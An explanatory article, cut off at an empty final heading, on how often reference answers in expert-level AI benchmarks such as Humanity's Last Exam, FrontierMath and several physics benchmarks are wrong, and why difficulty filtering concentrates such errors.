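# Establishing correct answers for evaluation questions at the limits of expert knowledge

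## What is a reference answer, and what can be wrong with it?

Researchers measure what AI systems know largely by giving them tests called benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a reference answer that a grader treats as correct when marking responses. The grader may be a person, a program or another AI model. An item is a question together with its reference answer and, if the author supplied one, a worked solution. The answer key is the full set of reference answers. A system's score is the share of its responses that the grader accepts.

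This works well as long as many people can check the key. Benchmarks have been moving away from that condition because language models became too good at the older ones. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, 2026, Nature) notes that models already scored above 90% on popular exams, which left little room to measure further progress. It presents a replacement, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), whose 2,500 questions cover dozens of subjects at the limits of specialist knowledge, where few people can tell whether the key is right.

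Developers, investors and governments use scores on these tests to judge how capable an AI system is and to decide what to do about it. Researchers also use questions of this kind to test methods for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, and a wrong answer key can make a good method look bad.

### From author to grader

One HLE item is about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, "as a percentage of all terrestrial matter". The reference answer is oganesson, element 118, which physicists have made a few atoms at a time in particle accelerators. It is at the bottom of helium's column in the periodic table.

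An item like this starts with one person. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) required each contributor to submit a question, an answer and a rationale (a short worked solution). Most errors enter at this stage. The contributor may make an arithmetic mistake, misremember a fact, or leave out a convention that seems too obvious to mention.

The organisers then gave each submission to several leading language models and kept the questions that the models answered differently from the author. A model that replied "radon" to the noble gas question would have been marked wrong even if radon is the better answer, so a question with a mistaken reference answer could pass this filter as easily as a hard question could.

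Human reviewers then rated the questions and suggested improvements in two rounds. They did not have to verify the full accuracy of a rationale if that would take more than five minutes, so they could approve an item without working out the answer. After release, the public could report faulty items through a "bug bounty", and the organisers audited items themselves.

Copying and formatting also introduce errors. The Stanford AI Lab describes a Thai-language benchmark for which text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral seven as a three, which changed the questions and made the answer key wrong. Items can also become invalid with age. The defects listed in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an item-by-item revision of HLE, include problems that later theoretical results have invalidated.

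In the last step, a language model grades the responses to HLE. It is instructed to judge only whether a response matches the reference answer, not to solve the problem itself. This is sensible because it keeps the grader's own mistakes in solving the problem out of the marking, but it also means that responses are marked against the reference answer even when that answer is wrong.

### True, accepted and recorded answers

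People who argue about whether an answer key is "right" often mean different things by the word. The ground truth is the correct answer. The accepted answer is the one experts in the field would currently give. The reference answer is the one someone entered in the answer key.

A reference answer can be wrong even when it comes from a leading journal. In 1999, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced in *Physical Review Letters* that they had made element 118. Other laboratories could not reproduce the result, the Berkeley group retracted it in 2001, and in 2002 the laboratory's director announced that one of its members had fabricated the data. Someone who relied on the paper to write a question in 2000 would have wrongly recorded, in good faith, that physicists had made element 118.

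The opposite error followed. For some years the accepted answer was still that nobody had made the element, although a Russian and American team at Dubna, near Moscow, had already done so. The team observed a genuine decay of the element in 2002, but waited for a confirming experiment in 2005 and announced the discovery in 2006. The international unions of chemistry and physics recognised it only in December 2015.

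An audit compares an answer key with what qualified reviewers conclude after investigating the questions, because nobody can compare the key with the ground truth directly. The share of reference answers that reviewers reject, called the expert disagreement rate, can therefore differ from the share that are wrong.

So is "oganesson" wrong? FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, criticised the item in 2025, and there is a good deal to dispute in it:

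- Oganesson is probably not a gas. Calculations put its melting point at around 52 °C, which would make it a solid at room temperature.
- It may not be noble either, if "noble" means chemically inert. *Thermochemical electronegativities of the elements* gives it an electronegativity (a measure of how strongly an atom attracts electrons) of 2.59, next to 2.62 for lead, and predicts a metal much more reactive than the noble gases. On the other hand, *How Far Can One Push the Noble Gases Towards Bonding?* counts it as the seventh noble gas without fuss, because of its place in the periodic table. Chemists use the term both ways.
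- The Dubna team detected one or two atoms in 2002, and the half-life is under a thousandth of a second. At almost every moment of that year the known amount on Earth was zero. If zero counts as "rarest", the date is idle, since the same answer would do for 1950.
- Geochemists do not normally count a few accelerator-made atoms as terrestrial matter. FutureHouse pointed to published lists of the noble gases in the Earth, one of them from 2002, that leave oganesson out. On that reading the answer is radon.

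The author presumably meant the year as a clue to the first synthesis, and the key is defensible if the question is read as asking for the member of the helium column of which the least had ever existed. But a chemist who answers "radon" has made no mistake in chemistry. The question does not specify which reading to use, and the key accepts only one.

### Kinds of defect

Auditors classify defects in varying levels of detail. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) distinguishes mislabelled solutions from badly written questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds grading issues. Zhai and colleagues use 19 categories: five for the problem, ten for the worked solution and four for the answer. Six categories are enough for most purposes.

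An ambiguous or underspecified question is one whose wording leaves more than one answer open, like the noble gas item. The missing detail can be small and technical. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists, most of them at Yale, audited six physics benchmarks. One question was about the lowest energy of a standard model of interacting spins, with all the coupling strengths set to one. Physicists commonly write spins in two ways, one with values half the size of the other. Because the energy depends on products of two spins, the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, and the question didn't specify which to use. Another question offered three values for an electron's time of flight but no timing or distance data from which to work it out, and the answer key listed 33 nanoseconds.

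A question can rest on a false premise. Zhai and colleagues describe a chemistry item about a complex of three protein molecules and three lipid molecules, whose author had given incorrect molecular masses, so no solution could fit the figures. With the correct masses, the complex is 101,553 daltons and each lipid is 1,501 daltons, which identifies the lipid as cardiolipin.

A good question can have a wrong reference answer. One HLE question describes how four stars appear to two observers in relative motion and requires the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two of the stars. The reference answer was −√2, but the correct value is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The author had the right algebra but made a mistake in the last line. Since 1 − cos θ is never negative, the ratio cannot be negative either, so anyone who checked the sign could have rejected the reference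 answer without knowing any relativity.

Some corrections are less clear-cut. In speculative decoding, one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece, with a probability that depends on the probabilities both models assign to it. An HLE item concerned the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The author's answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, reasoning that rounding is a property of the hardware, not the algorithm. They are right in theory, but an engineer running the check on a real machine might still side with the author, and the item seems at least as underspecified as it is wrong.

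Sometimes a question is clear but has several valid answers, and the key lists too few. If the task is to name a prime factor of 30 and the key is 5, a response of 3 is unfairly marked wrong. Ansari and colleagues found a similar problem in a condensed-matter item that required selecting every true statement from a list. The key listed two statements, but three were true once the experts supplied the missing assumptions.

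A reference answer can also be correct even though the solution behind it is faulty. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Zhai and colleagues note that errors confined to the solution do not change HLE scores, because marking usually uses only the question and the final answer. These errors do matter to anyone trying to verify the item, because a faulty derivation does not support its answer.

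Finally, a grader may reject a correct response even when nothing is wrong with the item itself. In a problem about a rope tied around three balls, a model gave the tension as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The reference answer was (√6/18)P, which is equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the same expression. But the scoring program compared the form of the two expressions and gave the model zero. The Stanford AI Lab gives a simpler example of a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "$4.00".

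A grader loosened to accept more correct answers also accepts more wrong ones. In a test of open-ended question answering reported in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A more lenient rule, which accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. Language models used as judges are better at recognizing paraphrases, but they can grade the same answer differently on different runs.

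These categories overlap in practice. In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, two reviewers independently labelled the errors on 196 of the questions as the model's, the grader's or the benchmark's. They disagreed on 56, and 34 of those disagreements were about whether the error was in the benchmark or the grader.

### Solving and checking

Each of these defects is harder to find near the limits of expertise, partly because there are too few qualified reviewers. Ansari and colleagues wanted to audit all 70 challenges in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, but completed only 56 because they lacked reviewers in the remaining subfields. A specialist may also need hours or days for such a problem, while HLE's reviewers had five minutes for each rationale. And often no textbook contains the answer. Phan and colleagues mention answers that rest on a decades-old paper or unpublished laboratory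 experience, which another expert in the field may never have come across.

Zhai and colleagues could neither certify nor repair 689 HLE items, and labelled each with the expertise needed to settle it. Among the items that had not passed their first screening, they judged nearly all the mathematics answers either right or wrong, but left roughly two thirds or more undecided in physics, engineering and the humanities.

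A question can be hard to solve and still have an answer that is easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm 83 × 97 in a minute, and the gap between finding and checking is far larger for numbers hundreds of digits long. An author can make a question like this as hard as they like without putting the key in doubt. But no quick test confirms the energy of the spin model, so a careful reviewer has to redo the calculation, preferably by another method. The official CritPt answers were not public, and the auditors had to solve each problem from scratch. Partial checks help, but mostly by catching wrong answers. The sign of the star ratio was enough to refute −√2, but a positive sign would not have shown that an answer was correct.

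A claim that something has been recorded in the literature is easier to confirm than to refute. One HLE item asks what adult snakeflies "have been recorded feeding on", and the key is nectar. A single paper reporting that observation would confirm the key. FutureHouse searched and found none, which casts doubt on the key but doesn't show that no such paper exists.

HLE's answers are "easily verifiable", as Phan and colleagues describe them, in the sense that a grader can compare a response with a short recorded answer in seconds. But for many of these items, checking whether the recorded answer is correct takes about as much work as solving the original problem.

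## How many reference answers to expert-level questions are wrong?

Few groups have checked the answer key of an expert-level benchmark at a large scale. Their estimates of the share of faulty items range from about 5% to 60%, and much of that spread arises because they checked different items and counted different things as faults. The best evidence concerns HLE, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and six physics benchmarks, one of which is the physics part of HLE.

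### Building Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues gathered questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to write a question that the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, would get wrong. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question was allowed one correct response, in case a model had guessed. About 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers. The organisers eventually released 2,500 and kept others in a private set.

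The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but little time for checking answers. The instructions set a five-minute limit on verifying a rationale and put the average review at three to five minutes. The scoring scale mostly measured difficulty. A question earned 4 out of 5 if it needed graduate-level knowledge or was otherwise challenging enough, and a reviewer who doubted the answer could mark it "unsure". In a second round, the organisers and their most thorough reviewers again selected largely for difficulty and interest. GPQA, an earlier set of graduate-level science questions, had other experts attempt each question, which HLE did not require of its reviewers.

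After release, the organisers also removed questions whose answers were easy to find with a web search. This is reasonable for a test of what models know, but it removed the questions whose answers an outsider could most easily check.

### Checking HLE against the literature

In July 2025 FutureHouse published *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. Its team compared the reference answers and rationales of the text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research, which FutureHouse's own literature-search agent helped to find. Experts in the two fields assessed a sample of 150 questions and concluded that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the answers. Research supported about 51%, and about 19% depended on assumptions or opinion.

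The 3.7-point margin is too narrow. It is one standard error for a sample of 150, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 22% to 37%.

One of FutureHouse's examples is about ampules, the sealed glass containers that hold a single dose of an injectable medicine. The question is how long an ampule can be used after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour, but FutureHouse could not find a source for that limit. That answer conflicts with the US standard for preparing sterile medicines, which does not allow pharmacists to store an opened ampule for any length of time. The standard's limits in hours apply to vials, which have a rubber stopper that reseals after the needle is removed.

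The case against the snakefly item is weaker. Entomologists have recorded adult snakeflies eating aphids, other small insects and pollen, but not nectar. That missing record is much weaker evidence against an answer than a professional standard that rules it out. An auditor who required more contrary evidence than FutureHouse did might have left the snakefly item in the undecided group.

### The organisers' reply

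The organisers had run their own audits. They first had experts from leading US research universities review a sample of 300 questions, and gave the question writers a chance to answer any objection. This audit was mainly meant to find out which kinds of question tended to be faulty, and it identified three: open-ended questions, questions that relied on rounded numbers, and questions from contributors who had had few submissions accepted. The organisers removed or revised similar questions throughout the set, then audited a fresh sample of 300. From this they estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set, or about 385 of the 2,500 questions. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 20%.

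In response to FutureHouse, they then separately reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when they counted every question to which at least one expert objected, a rule they described as close to FutureHouse's setting.

So there are four figures for one benchmark: 15.4%, 18%, 25% and 29%. They can all be accurate, because they count different things.

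The lowest figure covers every subject, including the mathematics that makes up a large part of HLE. The other three cover only the life sciences and chemistry, where experts disagree more often. Phan and colleagues point out that physicians frequently disagree about complex health questions too.

About 25% of the questions in the subset drew an objection from at least one reviewer, and about 18% were still in dispute after the other reviewers and the question's author had replied. More than a quarter of the initial objections therefore failed. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer and that the others had missed.

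That is a good reason to use more than one reviewer, but an objection can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct. Authors had a stake in defending their questions, and some of the answers came from their own unpublished experiments. If an author reports seeing a reaction happen in the laboratory, a reviewer cannot easily dispute it. The organisers wanted such questions because they test knowledge that is not on the internet. Under FutureHouse's method, by contrast, an answer counts as contradicted if the published papers conflict with it, even if the author is right.

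The organisers told their reviewers that, in a multiple-choice question, an author might only be asking for the most plausible of the options. This can lead reviewers to different verdicts. If a question asks for the cause of a symptom and the real cause is not among the five choices, a reviewer who compares the choices with each other may accept the official answer, while one who checks that answer against the literature will reject it.

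In chemistry and biology, experts still rejected 18% of answers after hearing the defence, and 29% of answers conflict with published work. I would not treat either figure as an upper limit, because FutureHouse judged another fifth of its sample to be neither supported nor contradicted by published work, and Zhai and colleagues could not settle 689 items in HLE as a whole.

### FrontierMath's first estimate

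Mathematics should be easier, because a proof or calculation does not depend on laboratory observations. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark designed to use this advantage. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, worked with more than 60 mathematicians to write hundreds of unpublished problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. Each answer is a definite object, such as a whole number or a matrix, that a program can compare with the key. The problems are also meant to be "guessproof", with less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics.

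The checking was stricter than for HLE. Each problem went to an expert mathematician, who had to verify that it was correct, look for ambiguities and rate its difficulty. Epoch AI then had a random subsample reviewed a second time, and about 1 problem in 20 had errors that needed correcting. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this to the error rate in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs.

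Few outsiders could test that estimate. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and all but a handful are secret so that models cannot train on them. Other mathematicians could inspect only the public samples, and the first of these made no sense as stated.

The problem was related to Artin's primitive root conjecture, which concerns the "order" of a number modulo a prime. The order of 2 modulo 7, for example, is 3, because 2³ = 8 is the first power of 2 to leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. For each number x, the problem defined a set of primes, Sₓ, by a condition on orders that took into account only their prime factors up to x. It then needed the density of Sₓ, meaning the fraction of all primes that belong to it, and gave this formula:

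dₓ = (number of primes in Sₓ) / (number of primes up to x)

But Sₓ is probably infinite, in which case the formula divides infinity by a finite number. The author meant to count the primes up to some other limit t, find the fraction of them in Sₓ, and let t grow while x stays fixed.

Assuming that Sₓ contains only primes up to x would make the formula give a number, but the instruction to ignore prime factors above x would then have no effect. The order of a number modulo p divides p − 1, so if p is at most x, the order has no prime factors above x.

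*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a March 2025 essay by a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, reported the mistake, which had taken five minutes to spot. The problem had been public for four months, and apparently nobody had told its authors. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed that the formula was nonsense, but replied that calling the whole problem nonsense went too far, since some models had tried approaches that gave roughly the right answer and so must have understood what was meant. If so, the reference answer may well have been correct despite the error in the question.

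### FrontierMath's revision

Epoch AI went on finding faults. By 2026 the benchmark had 350 problems: 300 in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate level to problems for advanced graduate students, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. The change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page describes three faults from January 2026, one in a grader and two in problem statements:

- In one Tier 4 problem the grader was at fault. Epoch AI re-graded the old responses and credited five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 with solving it.
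- In another, the problem statement was wrong. Epoch AI corrected it and gave it again to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem.
- A public problem also had a mistake in its statement, and several models had been giving the right answer to the question as printed, 281718171540. The grader had been marking them against the answer to the question that the author meant to ask.

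In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid, but wanted people to check them before it published new scores.

The final count was higher, with 147 of the 350 problems (42%) corrected or removed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, the new version of 12 June 2026 corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4.

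The hardest problems, those in Tier 4, were not noticeably more likely to have errors. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems (38%) and 128 of the 300 in the lower tiers (43%). It removed 14% of Tier 4 problems but less than 2% of the rest. It does not explain the removals, though research-level problems may be harder to repair.

Epoch AI called the errors "small but critical" in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), but has not published a breakdown into wrong answers, faulty problem statements and faulty graders. The January corrections included fixes to statements and graders, and the Artin problem needed a new formula but perhaps not a new answer. The 42% figure is therefore the share of problems with any kind of error, and the share with wrong reference answers must be lower if any of the corrections left the answer unchanged. Epoch AI also has not reported how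 many of the AI-assisted flags were false alarms.

Still, 42% is more than eight times the original estimate, and there are a few possible explanations.

Bad luck in the choice of subsample does not explain the gap between the error rates of 1 in 20 and 42%. Epoch AI did not give the subsample's size, but if it was only 20 problems and 42% of all problems were faulty, the chance of finding at most one faulty problem would be about 3 in 10,000. A result of 1 in 20 would be even less likely in a larger subsample.

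The benchmark's growth after the estimate cannot explain much of the gap, even if the new problems were worse. A version from late November 2024 had 180 problems. If 5% of those, or nine, were faulty, the other 138 faulty problems would have to be among the roughly 170 added later, making more than 80% of the later problems faulty.

The 2024 reviewers may have been more lenient, for example by excusing a missing condition that any specialist would assume. I expect this explains some of the difference, but I doubt it explains most of it, because Epoch AI described the errors as critical.

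The most likely explanation is that the second reviewers missed most of the errors. If the true error rate was already around 42%, they caught about one in eight. This is plausible because the problems take hours or days to solve, and someone reading a finished solution can easily accept a wrong step that they would have avoided, or at least questioned, when solving the problem themselves.

More generally, the error rate that a review finds is the true rate multiplied by the share of errors that the reviewers notice:

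observed rate = true rate × detection rate

A second reading measures only how many errors the reviewers find. If they find five in 100 problems, there could have been five errors in total, or 40 of which they caught an eighth. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing the reviewers' detection rate, which can be estimated, for example, by planting errors in some of the problems and counting how many they catch. Epoch AI did not report any such test in 2024. It discovered that its reviewers had missed errors only because a more powerful method of checking became available.

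The same applies to the revised key, since the new review must have missed some errors too. Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, gave the expected answer to 87% of the revised problems in Tiers 1–3 and 88% of those in Tier 4, which is somewhat reassuring. A match is good evidence that the key is right when the answer is a large number that is almost impossible to guess. But it is weaker evidence if similar models helped to correct the key, because the models could share a mistake.

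### Physics: auditing the rejected answers

Ansari and colleagues had noticed that models scored badly on physics benchmarks, although physicists who used the same models in their work found them very capable. In September 2026, they investigated whether the low scores came from flaws in the models or in the benchmarks.

Three of the six benchmarks, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, consist mainly of exercises like those in textbooks, exams and student competitions. Researchers wrote the questions for the other three: HLE-Physics, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory.

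To save their experts' time, they did not audit every question in the first four sets. They gave each question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, and sent it to the auditors only if the benchmark's own grader rejected the model's answer. On PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics the model had one attempt at each question. On PHYBench and HLE-Physics it had up to five, and a question went to the auditors only if every attempt failed. Physics PhD students then decided whether the fault was in the question or reference answer, in the grading, or in the model's answer. They found the following:

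| Benchmark | Questions tried | Rejected and audited | Question or key at fault | Grader at fault | Model at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

On the three sets from public sources, the auditors blamed the benchmark or the grader in 148 of 152 cases (97%). This doesn't mean that close to 97% of the questions were faulty.

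If a benchmark of 1,000 questions has ten wrong reference answers, and a model answers all but one question correctly, the grader will reject 11 responses: the model's one mistake and the ten correct answers that don't match the key. An audit of these rejections would find the key wrong in ten of the 11 cases, or 91%, even though only 1% of the whole key is wrong. As the model improves, this share approaches 100%, however few errors the key contains.

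In 91 of the 148 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer, usually because it was in a different form. The other 57 had a faulty question or reference answer, which is 19% of the 300 questions tried.

An example from UGPhysics concerns a weight on a spring that moves against friction. At critical damping, there is just enough friction for the weight to return to its resting position as quickly as possible without swinging past it. The question asks whether the weight could ever reach that position sooner with less friction, and the reference answer is "no". In fact it can, though it then overshoots. The reference answer would be defensible if the question had specified "without overshooting", so the auditors could equally have called this a wrong answer or an incomplete question, but they used one category for both.

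### What the physics audit missed

The 19% is a minimum, because nobody checked the questions on which the grader accepted the model's answer. Some of those could be faulty too. The model may have made the same mistake as the question writer, reproduced an incorrect published solution, or happened to use the convention the question writer had in mind.

CMT-Benchmark gives an idea of how many faults an audit might miss if it checked only the questions a model failed, because its auditors checked all 50 questions. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 of those and dropped the other. Across the model's four scored attempts, the grader accepted at least one answer on 36 questions and rejected every answer on the remaining 14. Even if all 14 were faulty, an audit of only those questions would have missed at least 16 of the 30 faulty ones.

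On HLE-Physics, where the auditors did look only at failures, they found faults in 86 of 202 questions (43%). That is nearly three times the HLE organisers' estimate of 15.4% for the whole benchmark, and if the auditors' judgements were right, it too is a minimum.

Some of the items judged faulty may have been sound. The reviewers could see the model's response and a preliminary AI-written review, and some may have blamed the question because the model's derivation was fluent. Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 HLE-Physics cases and disagreed on 24. In each dispute, one reviewer blamed the question or key, and a third review decided the outcome. Even without the 24 disputed cases, 62 faulty items remain, which is 31% of the questions and still twice the organisers' figure.

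Physics questions may be worse than the rest of HLE. The two audits also had different rules. Ansari and colleagues counted a question as faulty if it left out an assumption needed to work out the intended answer, and they did not ask the question writers to respond. A writer who can reply can explain which convention they meant, and a reviewer may then withdraw the objection. But someone taking the test has only the question, so the stricter rule seems fairer for scoring models.

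The auditors did not have CritPt's official answers, so they could judge only whether each question was complete and consistent. They found defects in 21 of the 56 questions they reviewed (38%), a count that could not include wrong reference answers. Ansari and colleagues mention that Anthropic had separately commissioned an expert audit of CritPt, which led to corrections in 31 problem statements.

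There are indirect signs that the official answers or the official grading have problems too. Before the auditors repaired any wording, GPT-5.6-Sol's answers to the 56 questions they reviewed agreed with theirs 83% of the time. Under the official marking, the same model scored 32% on the full set of 70. Even if it had failed all 14 questions that the auditors did not review, it would have scored about 66% on the full set by the auditors' standard, twice its official score. Either the official marking counts many correct answers as wrong, or the auditors and the model agree on many wrong answers. The auditors could use AI tools as long as they verified the results, so I would not dismiss the second explanation, but the other benchmarks make the first more likely.

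### The range of estimates

| Items | Who checked, and how | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, all subjects | Phan and colleagues: experts reviewed 300 questions and authors could reply | Experts still disagreed with the item | 15.4% |
| HLE, biology, chemistry and health | Phan and colleagues: several experts per question | Experts still disagreed after discussion | about 18% |
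| The same items | The same reviews | At least one expert objected | 25% |
| HLE, text-only chemistry and biology | FutureHouse: experts and a literature-search agent | Published research contradicted the answer | 29% |
| FrontierMath, 2024 | Besiroglu and colleagues: second review of a random subsample | An error that needed correction | about 5% |
| FrontierMath, 2026 | Epoch AI: AI-assisted review followed by human review | Epoch AI corrected or removed the problem | 42% |
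| PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics | Ansari and colleagues: only questions the model failed, out of 300 | Faulty question or reference answer | at least 19% |
| HLE-Physics | Ansari and colleagues: only questions the model failed, out of 202 | Faulty question or reference answer | at least 43% (31% without disputed cases) |
| CMT-Benchmark | Ansari and colleagues: all 50 questions | Faulty question or reference answer | 60% |
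| CritPt | Ansari and colleagues: 56 of 70 questions | Faulty question only | 38% |

The 5% estimate for FrontierMath is out of date, and the 60% estimate for CMT-Benchmark comes from only 50 questions, each with a single reviewer. The other estimates range from about 15% to 43%. If a new benchmark of expert-level questions has had only ordinary peer review, I would expect the share of items that need correcting to fall in that range.

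Nobody has published a comparable range for wrong reference answers alone, because most auditors count faulty questions and faulty answers together. FutureHouse's 29% is the closest estimate, but it covers only two subjects in one benchmark.

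## Why do hard questions collect wrong answers, and what does that do to scores?

The usual way of selecting hard questions also selects wrong answers. Specialists writing about their own subjects can therefore produce a hard benchmark with an alarming error rate, 15% or more, without being careless.

### How a difficulty filter concentrates errors

HLE's filter let through questions that leading models answered differently from the author, whether the question was hard or the author was wrong.

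Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have wrong reference answers. The models can solve 80% of the other 950, so the filter discards 760 and keeps 190. It also keeps all 50 questions with wrong answers if no model makes the same mistake as the author. Of the 240 questions that remain, 50 (about 21%) have wrong reference answers.

In general, if a share e of the submitted questions have wrong reference answers and the models solve a share s of the sound ones, then

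share wrong among those kept = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

Better models make the result worse. If they solve 95% of the sound questions, only about 48 of those remain alongside the same 50 wrong ones, and the share of wrong ones rises to about 51%. The share rises because the stronger models remove more of the sound questions and none of the wrong ones, not because the question writers were more careless.

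The filter multiplies the ratio of wrong to sound questions by 1/(1 − s), which is 5 in the first case and 20 in the second. If the models solved 80% of the sound questions, reviewers must catch 80% of the surviving wrong answers to bring their share back to 5%, and this rises to 95% if the models solved 95%. HLE's reviewers had five minutes for each rationale, and FrontierMath's second reviewers probably caught about one error in eight.

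HLE's 15.4% disagreement rate could arise even if its question writers rarely made mistakes. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, or 19%, got past the models. If each attempt had been a separate question, and every question with a wrong answer had got past the models, an error rate of only 3% among the writers would have made about 16% of the surviving questions wrong. This calculation is rough because reviewers removed some bad questions afterwards, experts can reject an item for reasons other than a wrong answer, and many attempts were presumably new versions of a question that a model had just solved.

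An author who keeps revising a question until the models fail will stop either when the question becomes hard enough or when a revision introduces a mistake.

The formula assumes that models never match a wrong reference answer. In practice they sometimes do, by guessing in a multiple-choice question or by making the same slip as the author. If they match a share m of the wrong answers, the filter removes those questions too, and e in the formula becomes e(1 − m) wherever it stands for the wrong questions that survive:

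share wrong among those kept = e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − s))

With m at 20%, the 21% in the first example falls to 17% and the 51% in the second falls to 46%. The filter still raises the share of wrong answers in the key as long as models match wrong answers less often than they solve sound questions. It would lower that share only if the reverse were true, which could happen with popular misconceptions. If the author and the models have all learned the same false "fact", the models give the author's answer and the organisers discard the question as too easy. The errors that remain are more likely to be mistakes the models don't share.

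### A comparison of random and missed questions

The same reasoning applies to a finished benchmark. Wrong reference answers should be more common among the questions a strong model gets wrong than in the benchmark as a whole.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh et al., 2026) made this comparison on three sets of multiple-choice questions that AI models had written from textbooks. An expert in each field solved a random sample of the questions without relying on the reference answers, then did the same for a sample of questions that at least one of two strong models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had missed. Each question took about 24 minutes on average.

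| Subject | Wrong answers in the random sample | Wrong answers among missed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 of 100 | 1 of 15 |
| Corporate finance | 0 of 80 | 0 of 47 |
| Personal finance | 0 of 22 | 1 of 26 |
| Total | 3 of 202 (1.5%) | 2 of 88 (2.3%) |

The difference is in the expected direction but far too small to show anything. The second sample contained two wrong answers, which is compatible with either no selection effect or one at full strength. The expected number is about 1.3 if missed questions were no worse than the rest, and at most about four if the effect were at full strength, given that the better model missed between 28% and 50% of the questions in each set.

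The design also makes the effect harder to find. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, so if either model made a mistake in the key, it could easily make the same mistake when it took the test. The grader would then accept the wrong answer, and the question would be less likely to enter the sample of missed questions. A better test would use a benchmark written by people, with more errors in its key.

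### Authors, prizes and tricks

The filter multiplies whatever error rate the authors start with, and some features of hard benchmarks probably raise that rate.

Prize money is one reason hard questions collect wrong answers. HLE's prizes went to questions the models had failed. Once a question had met that condition, its author had little reason to check the answer again, since finding a mistake could lose them the prize and a place among the paper's co-authors. It is hard to tell how much this mattered. The organisers' first audit found more problems among contributors with few accepted submissions, but inexperience would explain that just as well.

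GPQA's organisers spent more of their money on checking. In an essay hosted by NYU, one of them puts the cost at about $120,000 and the average pay at almost $100 an hour. By the essay's rough breakdown, writing a question took 30 minutes and having five other people attempt it took another 90. The non-experts among those five could earn large bonuses for answering correctly, and spent more than 35 minutes on each question. The organiser still expects that some mistakes remain.

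Trick questions can also have wrong answers when they depend on an unusual reading of the question, as the noble gas item does. A model that reads the question in the ordinary way fails, so the item passes the filter, and whether the answer key is right depends on a reading that the author never stated. Questions built on quirks of language models, such as their old difficulty in counting the r's in "strawberry", don't carry this risk because their answers are easy to check. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, criticized them in a podcast for a different reason, which is that success on them shows little about a model outside a narrow niche.

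The third difficulty is that a question's author may be the only person involved who knows the material. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that experts are the least likely to state their assumptions, because they take the context for granted. Its AI auditor examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. In mathematics and science, about two thirds of the major problems it flagged were in the wording of the question, such as a missing condition. The auditor also makes mistakes. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major flags from across the subjects.

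A second expert does not always help. As the NYU essay points out, two people in the same subfield can know quite different things. A reviewer may fail to derive the answer because the question leaves something out, or because it relies on something the reviewer never learned.

Difficulty itself may matter less than these features of how people write and select questions. FrontierMath's research-level problems needed correction or removal about as often as its easier ones.

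### What wrong answers do to a score

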